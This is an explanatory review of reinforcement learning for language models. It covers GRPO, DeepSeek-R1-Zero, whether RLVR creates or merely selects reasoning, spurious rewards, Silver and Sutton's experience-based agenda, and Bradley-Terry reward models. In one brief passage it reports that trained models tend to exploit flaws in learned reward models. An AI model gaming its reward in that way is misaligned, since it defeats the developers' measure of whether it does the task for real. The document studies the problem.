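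Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, keep ordinary text but have the model reason in writing before it predicts the next token. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. The model tries different lines of reasoning, and its reasoning changes the context from which it predicts, but the document continues the same way whatever the model writes.

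The experiment was narrower than the method's name suggests. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with solutions. The starting model, using ordinary prediction, got 20.4 per cent of the hardest tokens right, and the new model got 23.8 per cent. After both models went through the same further round of RLVR, the new model solved 58.3 per cent of a set of 200 problems and the starting model solved 52.7 per cent, a difference of about 11 problems.

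*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) used models that had not been post-trained and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. The model writes a thought before predicting the next token. The reward is the log-probability it then gives the correct token, minus the log-probability given by a slightly older, averaged copy of the model without the thought. A thought that raises the probability of "nut" from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 gets a reward of one bit. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward, and no outside checker is needed. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests, before and after all the models received the same post-training.

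| Starting model | Last part of pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Nothing added | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | More prediction on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B | Prediction up to 20 trillion tokens | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B | Prediction up to 19.8 trillion tokens, then RLP on 250 million | 61.3 | 68.1 |

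In a separate test on the smaller model, RLP on 170 million tokens scored 43.4, while prediction with equal computation, enough for 6 billion tokens, scored 38.0, so extra computation does not fully explain the gains. But in the larger model, post-training cut the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. Most of the early advantage was probably a habit of working step by step, which post-training teaches anyway. RLP also lowered some individual scores. Before post-training, the larger model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, dropped from 70.6 to 57.2 with RLP.

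In these experiments, reward is used only after long pretraining by prediction. Meta researchers have since used it from the start. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) train a model to write the next 128 tokens of a document, and a stronger, finished model judges the attempts for quality, safety and factual accuracy. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way from random weights, its win rate for quality was 31 percentage points higher than with standard pretraining. At the start, the model's own attempts are useless, so it learns from the original text and the stronger model's rewriting of it. Its own attempts begin to win only later. The judge and the rewriter had also learned by prediction.

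How much prediction a model needs before reward becomes useful seems to depend on the task. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, were enough for a pass/fail reward to raise accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2 to 18 per cent. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, though, some runs did not improve at all, depending on the random seed. Reward was less effective on competition problems. Making the model four times larger did not increase the gain from reward, but another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased it substantially. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar dependence in chess, where a model's prediction loss can be used to forecast how well it will play after reinforcement learning, and reward adds little to a weakly pretrained model. However, the best share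 of computation to give reinforcement learning rises as total computation grows.

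## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the stage of language-model training that most resembles AlphaZero's, because the reward depends only on whether the model's own attempts succeed. If rewarding correct answers produces reasoning, that is close to what Silver and colleagues predicted. But it is hard to tell whether the reward created the reasoning or selected something the model had already learned in pretraining.

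### One update with GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and most of the studies below use it or a close relative. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network by comparing the model's answers with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure:

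1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, 16 in R1's case.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

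Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a much stronger effect than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. The advantages don't depend on the scale of the reward, so they are the same in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a successor to GRPO and uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

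Two other terms limit how fast the model changes. Clipping stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. With an upper limit of 40 per cent, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push above 0.14 until the model writes new answers. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the run. DAPO drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

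### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best evidence for "reward is enough" at this stage is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tried.

DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found that, over long training, the model being trained tends to exploit their flaws.

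Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

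Some of the AIME problems may have been in the pretraining text, since DeepSeek concedes that its filter cannot catch paraphrased problems. A Chinese olympiad from later in 2024 is a better test because it took place after the base model's data ended. R1-Zero solved 88.1 per cent of its problems on a single attempt, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, solved 43.2 per cent.

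The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one sample, the model stops partway through an equation, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. Only the final answer and the tags earned reward, so the ability to check its own work seems to have arisen implicitly, because it helped the model get the answer right. Word counts are only crude evidence of this, though, since a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake.

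The improvement was also narrower than the word "intelligence" suggests. On a test of following formatting instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1. On AlpacaEval, a test of general assistance, they scored 24.7 and 70.0. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which did not lower its reward. DeepSeek had to add data and other rewards to produce a usable assistant. Silver and colleagues expected intelligence to depend little on the choice of reward, but here the abilities that appeared matched what was rewarded rather closely. One could answer that their argument was about rich environments, and that a set of exam questions is not one.

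### The need for first successes

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of such a group among 16 answers is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Share of groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 15 per cent |
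| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016 per cent |

At a success rate of 30 per cent, almost every group is useful. At 1 in 1,000, the model has to write about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to get one useful group. At 1 in a million, the 5.3 million answers R1-Zero wrote during training would have included about five successes.

R1-Zero did not face this problem, because its base model already solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. At that rate, 93 per cent of groups would have been useful if every problem had been equally hard. *DeepSeek-R1* traces this ability to the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many written-out chains of reasoning. The text also included web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had generated, although DeepSeek had not added these on purpose. The model could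 therefore write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. DeepSeek's claim that reinforcement learning removes the need for human-labelled reasoning is fair as far as labels go, but the method still depended on an enormous amount of human reasoning in the pretraining text.

Developers can make better use of a model's existing successes. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), for example, describes discarding questions that the model always or never gets right. This saves computation but does not produce a first correct answer to a question the model never solves.

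### Whether reward creates or selects

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. It proves that the loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. In this simple case, a single update therefore only selects among answers the model has already produced.

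Many updates in a row can do more than a single update, because each one changes the answers the model writes, and some of those may be new. Wang and colleagues tested this with a very small model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. From imitation, the model learned which points tended to occur together in the example routes. It learned more of the actual connections from reinforcement learning, because its own attempts included correct routes missing from the examples. However, its routes kept getting less varied, even after it had solved every training problem.

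Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested full-sized language models for new abilities by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. It can reveal abilities that barely show in ordinary scores, since a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts scores 1 per cent at pass@1 but 92 per cent at pass@256.

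They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt each, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models from before RLVR caught up and then overtook them. The table shows one of their own runs, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a separate set. All scores are percentages.

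| Model | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on the first attempt nearly tripled on the similar problems, while the share that the model could solve at all fell by 5 percentage points, or about 43 problems. With many attempts at each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, another trained version of the same model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

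A right answer to a mathematics problem can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, 24 had at least one valid solution. In one AIME solution that they print as correct, the model has to work out how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It gets a negative number, remarks that this is impossible and tries again, the behaviour that seemed so striking in R1-Zero. It then reaches the right answer, 73, using the right formula, but it makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel. It adds the four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. A program that checks only the final answer would have rewarded this solution despite the mistakes.

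These results suggest that RLVR, as developers ran it in early 2025, discovers little that is new, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Whether a base model was "already able" to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Given enough games, a program that plays random legal moves in Go would play one as good as AlphaZero's, but nobody concludes that AlphaZero learned nothing. Yue and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical. That is a reasonable cutoff, but the difference is still one of degree. Also, a person without an answer key cannot tell which of 256 attempts is right, so answering correctly the first time is a real ability.

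The training runs were short, too. The run in the table had 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and used a much smaller model. The paper's results also include exceptions to the pattern. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms it compares, finished ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, though only by about half a point, which may be due to chance.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model already contains the trained models' lines of reasoning. Their evidence is that, on two AIME problems, the base model rated the trained models' answers about as probable as the answers it typically writes itself. But this measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million times, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent, so the comparison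 could easily miss it.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by counting gains and losses question by question. Across the models and tests it covers, more questions lost a verified success after RLVR than gained one. Some questions did gain one, so the limit is not absolute.

### Why training stays close to the base model

Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model makes RLVR possible but also limits it. The habits the model learned in pretraining let it produce some correct answers from the start, which RLVR can then reward. Those habits also determine which answers it tries. Most answers that depart from them are nonsense and receive no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already did.

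*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes more of the problem to the usual form of the KL penalty, which is largest for answers that the reference model would almost never write. It proposes reversing the direction in which the penalty compares the two models. The evidence on this is mixed. When Yue and colleagues added the usual penalty, the model's score at 128 attempts fell sharply, as one would expect if the penalty discouraged exploration. But the models in their main experiments fell behind their base models even without the penalty. Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect in their small model, where the penalty preserved variety and lowered accuracy.

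Yue and colleagues did find that distillation let a model solve more problems, however many attempts it was allowed. They fine-tuned a small model on long solutions written by R1. This result does not settle whether reward can create reasoning, because R1 had learned partly from reward. The small model may have learned something that R1 gained through reinforcement learning, or something that was already in R1's much larger base model.

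### Longer training and combined skills

Researchers at NVIDIA argue that most experiments stop too early. Their 2025 paper, *ProRL*, claims that a long enough run reaches solutions that the starting model does not find. *Scaling Up RL* describes the method in detail. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, they restarted the optimiser and replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current model. A fixed reference would increasingly have limited how much the model could learn.

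*Scaling Up RL* reports improvements of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. These gains are in single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether the solutions were new. The test puzzles came from the same 96 automatically generated types as the training puzzles, so practice on those types probably explains part of the gain in logic. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on R1's solutions, so it was not a raw base model.

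It is also hard to show that training reached a solution the starting model could not find, because a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1 per cent. If training then raises that rate to 80 per cent, the solution looks new even though the starting model would have found it with more attempts. Similarly, the trained model might solve some of the problems that Yue and colleagues count as lost if it had more attempts.

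Artificial tasks make the question easier to answer, because researchers know what the model was trained on. In the 2025 paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple operations on strings of letters and then rewarded it for applying two in succession. The model could then handle longer combinations than any it had been trained on. Training it by imitation on the same kind of problem did not have this effect. One objection is that applying known operations in a row creates no new operation.

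This objection is less damaging for long tasks, because small differences in the reliability of each step compound. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Training has only selected better steps, but the model now regularly produces solutions it almost never produced before. Its chance of completing a hundred-step problem rises from practically zero to about 1 in 170, which is high enough for further training to begin. Repeated selection can therefore teach a model to solve problems that were initially out of reach, provided that each stage of training makes it succeed often enough for the next stage to work.

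A curriculum, which arranges problems from easier to harder, relies on the same principle. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the share of useful groups rises from 1.6 to 56 per cent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues directly in its title, which also includes the words "Beyond the Base Model". If the paper is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found is partly due to the choice and order of problems rather than to reward itself.

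### Random rewards and better sampling

Other experiments support the view that RLVR mainly selects among behaviors the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained about 21 percentage points on MATH500, compared with about 29 from accurate rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing.

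Random rewards can still change what a model does because of clipping, which limits how much an update can raise or lower a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, zero. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12 before clipping stops the increase. A token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because no probability can exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, this included working through problems by writing code, which happens to help with mathematics.

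Accurate rewards are still useful, since they did better even on Qwen and the other models improved little without them. But the finding means that a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence of learning unless researchers also test a random reward, and preferably more than one family of models.

Gains on well-known tests may also come from memorised answers. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) considers models that saw the answers to their reinforcement-learning problems in earlier training and so can answer correctly without reasoning. It proposes a training method to discourage this. Memorisation could also distort Yue and colleagues' results, because a base model that remembers an answer gets credit for being able to work it out. Their coding results are less vulnerable, since the tests included problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, and a program has to pass every test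 case.

Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also from 2025, changed only how they drew answers from the base model. Their method favours answers with a high overall probability under that model. For example, if the model gives two complete answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them gives about 0.84 and 0.16. Without any reward, training or checking program, the method came close to GRPO on mathematics and did better on some other tests. But it needs considerably more computation for each answer, and it helps only where the model's most likely answer is a good one. Reinforcement learning can correct a model that strongly favours a wrong answer, as long as the model sometimes produces a right one.

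Reward can also improve answers without changing the model. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly try to combine four numbers to make 24. Before each new attempt, they put its earlier attempts into the prompt, each with a number labelled "Reward". The model solved more puzzles over successive rounds, even though it had supplied the scores itself, and it did worse when they removed the rewards. They cite the reward-is-enough hypothesis in support of their design, but their results fit it only in a limited sense, because the model's ability to use a score came from its earlier training.

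### The share of computation spent on reinforcement learning

If the ability to reason comes mostly from pretraining, one might expect reinforcement learning to need little computation, as was the case for R1. R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 processor hours already mentioned, or about 3.6 per cent of the time spent pretraining the base model. The 147,000 hours leave out preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

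The share is even smaller when measured in tokens. Even if every answer in R1-Zero's training had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the number it processed in pretraining. The share is larger in hours because generating one token at a time uses processors less efficiently than processing a finished text.

Developers have since spent more. DeepSeek said that its post-training budget for V3.2, released in late 2025, exceeded 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Outsiders cannot check that claim, and it should be treated with caution because it comes from a product launch. Small models can also receive a large amount of training for their size. NVIDIA's prolonged run took about 16,000 processor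 hours, roughly four times as many per active parameter as R1-Zero's.

Estimates for the leading models of 2026 are therefore very uncertain. The chess experiments described in the previous section suggest that the best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning rises with total computation. That would fit the trend, but a chess model is a weak basis for a forecast. Companies also categorize training computation differently, so two laboratories could do the same work and report quite different shares. "Post-training" includes supervised fine-tuning, and much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into writing answers that developers may later reuse as fine-tuning data or even as pretraining text.

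## The authors' reply that agents must learn from experience

Silver and Sutton, two of the four researchers behind "reward is enough", accept that language models owe their success to human data, and they regard this as a weakness. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter they released in April 2025, they grant that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they doubt that imitation alone can surpass people in many important fields. They say agents must learn mainly from experience to do that, meaning data an agent generates by acting in its environment.

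### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton expect developers to run out of the high-quality text that can still improve a strong model, and they say that progress from supervised learning alone is already slowing. They also argue that human text can't include a theorem nobody has thought of, and that a model that learns to reason as people do also picks up their mistakes. A model trained on human thought five thousand years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained a thousand years ago by God, and one trained three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world.

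That is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but a weaker one against starting with it, because the scientists who ran the later experiments had first spent years learning what their predecessors knew.

Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in rewards from human raters. Someone who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject a good recipe that looks wrong, so the agent can't discover anything the rater fails to appreciate. If a user bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward reflects what happened. They call this a grounded reward, and sketch a way for users to steer it. They also want agents to learn over months or years, to act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Such training is much closer to the setting of the 2021 paper than training on separate prompts is.

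They count reasoning models as early evidence for their view, and quote DeepSeek on the strategies R1 developed from incentives alone. This makes their forecast hard to test, because they can credit experience if a language model surpasses people after reinforcement learning and blame human data if it doesn't. A more informative question is how much a system could have learned without the human data.

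### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

AlphaZero needed no human data. According to Communications of the ACM, AlphaGo's successors learned without such data or any prior knowledge except the rules, and later ones learned without the rules.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from experience. When a program plays against itself, every game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a success to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. By contrast, a beginner that submits random symbols as a proof almost always fails. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of this kind never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

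AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, is their main example of a system that got further. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. It first learned from about 100,000 proofs mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the checker. In 2024, AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton add that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

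Human proofs were therefore only about 0.1 per cent of the total, but their share doesn't measure how much they mattered. Suppose studying them raised a beginner's success rate from one attempt in a million to one in a hundred. The beginner would then find new proofs 10,000 times as fast, and everything it learned afterwards would depend on that start. The chapter describes no run without the human proofs, so we can't tell from it how far AlphaProof would have got on its own. People also supplied the formal language and the checker.

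Researchers have tried to give language models something like Go's self-play. In *Absolute Zero*, a method from 2025, a model writes programming problems and then solves them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. The model is also rewarded for writing problems that it solves sometimes but not always, so their difficulty roughly matches its ability, as an evenly matched opponent's play would in Go. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that the reinforcement-learning stage used no human-written problems or solutions. But the experiments started from Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. They therefore show that a pretrained model can improve without further human examples, but leave open whether a model could learn to solve these problems without any.

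### Learning a language from reward

A system that acquired a human language from reward alone would be much stronger evidence for the 2021 conjecture, but Silver and Sutton do not name one.

Han and colleagues considered this infeasible because first successes would be so rare. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. Their proposal to start with a tiny vocabulary might help with that, but another obstacle would remain because languages are conventions. Agents that had to cooperate might well invent their own language, but no experiment with acorns would teach them that English speakers call the things "acorns". They could learn that only from people or from something people had written.

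Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. On this view, an agent could read a library as part of its experience, which makes the contrast with pretraining less sharp. The agent would still choose what to read and learn from the effects of what it said, whereas a model in pretraining does neither.

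Sutton has since conceded a good deal about language. "Reward is enough" (2021) expressed doubt that language modelling would be sufficient for language in full. In a 2026 interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called language models an amazing and totally unanticipated breakthrough in the skilful use of language. He put this skill at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", without explaining the figure, and objected to treating it as all of intelligence.

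### Goals and frozen weights

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that next-token prediction is not a goal in the world. This objection applies to pretraining, but it is much weaker against a model trained with RLVR, because that model's own answers determine its reward.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton complained mostly that developers stop adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before people use it. His interviewers pointed out that assistants remember things about their users and learn from the conversation. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, replied that extra context changes the model's state without teaching it anything new. By contrast, the 2025 chapter's definition of reinforcement learning includes an agent that adapts within its context in response to feedback.

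Updating the weights after every conversation would be easy, but it tends to destroy what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". His design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives each weight its own learned step size, which controls how far a new example can move it. Most step sizes would be tiny, so most of what the model has learned would be preserved. He also wants to keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses their variety. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could not apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

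Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, which developers generate for training when human text runs short. Javed gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody would have to understand the problem well enough to produce the right data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. When the interviewers replied that self-driving cars learn successfully in simulators, Javed said engineers have to keep fixing the simulator wherever it differs from the road. He would rather have agents learn their own model of the world and correct it themselves.

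Sutton then claimed that nobody has yet built a system that learns a model and plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. Sutton's chapter with Silver cites a counterexample to the original claim, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

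In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton also argued that no animal learns from examples of the correct output, because nobody can show a child which muscles to move to say "Paris". This is a reasonable point about bodily movement, but it does not apply to language models, because pretraining gives them the correct output.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the "superlearner" it intends to build: "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience. Their description is partly promotional, because they are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in the company.

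Silver has a scientific reason for leaving out human knowledge. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying that knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. Someone trying to answer that question might avoid pretraining even if it worked better.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. The company had no product when Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* described its plans earlier in 2026. Neither article reports a research result.

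Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026. Unlike Silver's company, Ineffable, they accept pretraining. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much of it as they want, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton likewise said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and expected people to copy an experienced agent instead of training each new one from scratch. If Oak Lab succeeds, it will show the value of continual learning, but perhaps not whether reward can replace human data. Ineffable's plan tests the conjecture more directly. Sutton's objection to simulators may also apply to that plan, because Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it".

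Oak Lab's long-term target is a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts. Javed conceded that this is impossible with current technology, since merely storing that many parameters would probably take more power. Sutton replied that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need about 20. Neither described any results from the company. Javed also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, so poor early results would be weak evidence against the idea.

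Sutton seems to have become less confident in existing methods. In their 2025 chapter, he and Silver wrote that current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls today's deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas.

### The case for starting with pretraining

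Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in 2025 that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution prepares their brains before birth. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model enough knowledge for later trial and error to work. Like Roitblat's objection to AlphaZero, this argument counts against Ineffable's plan much more than against the original hypothesis, which allows for inborn knowledge.

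The Transformer article uses driving as evidence that people learn from remarkably little experience. Its writer passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, while the system in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. But a teenager starts those 50 hours with knowledge from many years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. An agent without such knowledge has to get it from its own trials, and trials in the physical world are slow. Silver and Sutton make a related point when they say that a drug trial cannot finish overnight, however clever the system that designed the drug.

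Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, are less clearly on the other side. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying in 2025 that scaling language models will not be enough for human-level AI. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field had returned to an age of research. Both statements fit Sutton's view of language models quite well, but LeCun disagrees with Silver about what should replace these models. His design learns largely by observation, predicting an abstract summary of what it will see or read instead of every pixel or word. A separate part acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using a model of this kind from Meta moved objects it had never seen, on command. LeCun would therefore keep prediction as a main source of knowledge and change what the system predicts.

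Pretraining may supply values as well as knowledge. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models before agents that learn only from reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data could make AI systems harder to interpret. They also suggest that an agent learning from experience could notice when its behaviour worries people and change it. But the agent would have a reason to change its behaviour only if its reward depended on people's concern.

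## Reward models that give one score

Raters in RLHF only choose between answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. Turning many people's choices into one number also determines whose preferences count and by how much. RLHF therefore tests Vamplew and colleagues' objection to single-number rewards more closely than RLVR does.

### From comparisons to a score

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

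P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe how developers usually get such a score. They take a language model and replace the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training then reduces the loss

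−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. Each of their choices pushes the gap d, A's score minus B's, up with strength 1 − σ(d), and each of the other 40 choices pushes it down with strength σ(d). The pushes balance when σ(d) = 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same however strongly the 40 feel, because each of them can only choose A or B.

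Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons and loss, but computes the score from the assistant's own probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these scores depend more on exact wording and often rank answers less accurately when the answers are paraphrased or translated. The score therefore reflects the network's design as well as the raters' choices.

### The InstructGPT objective

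For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. They then trained the assistant to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(text).

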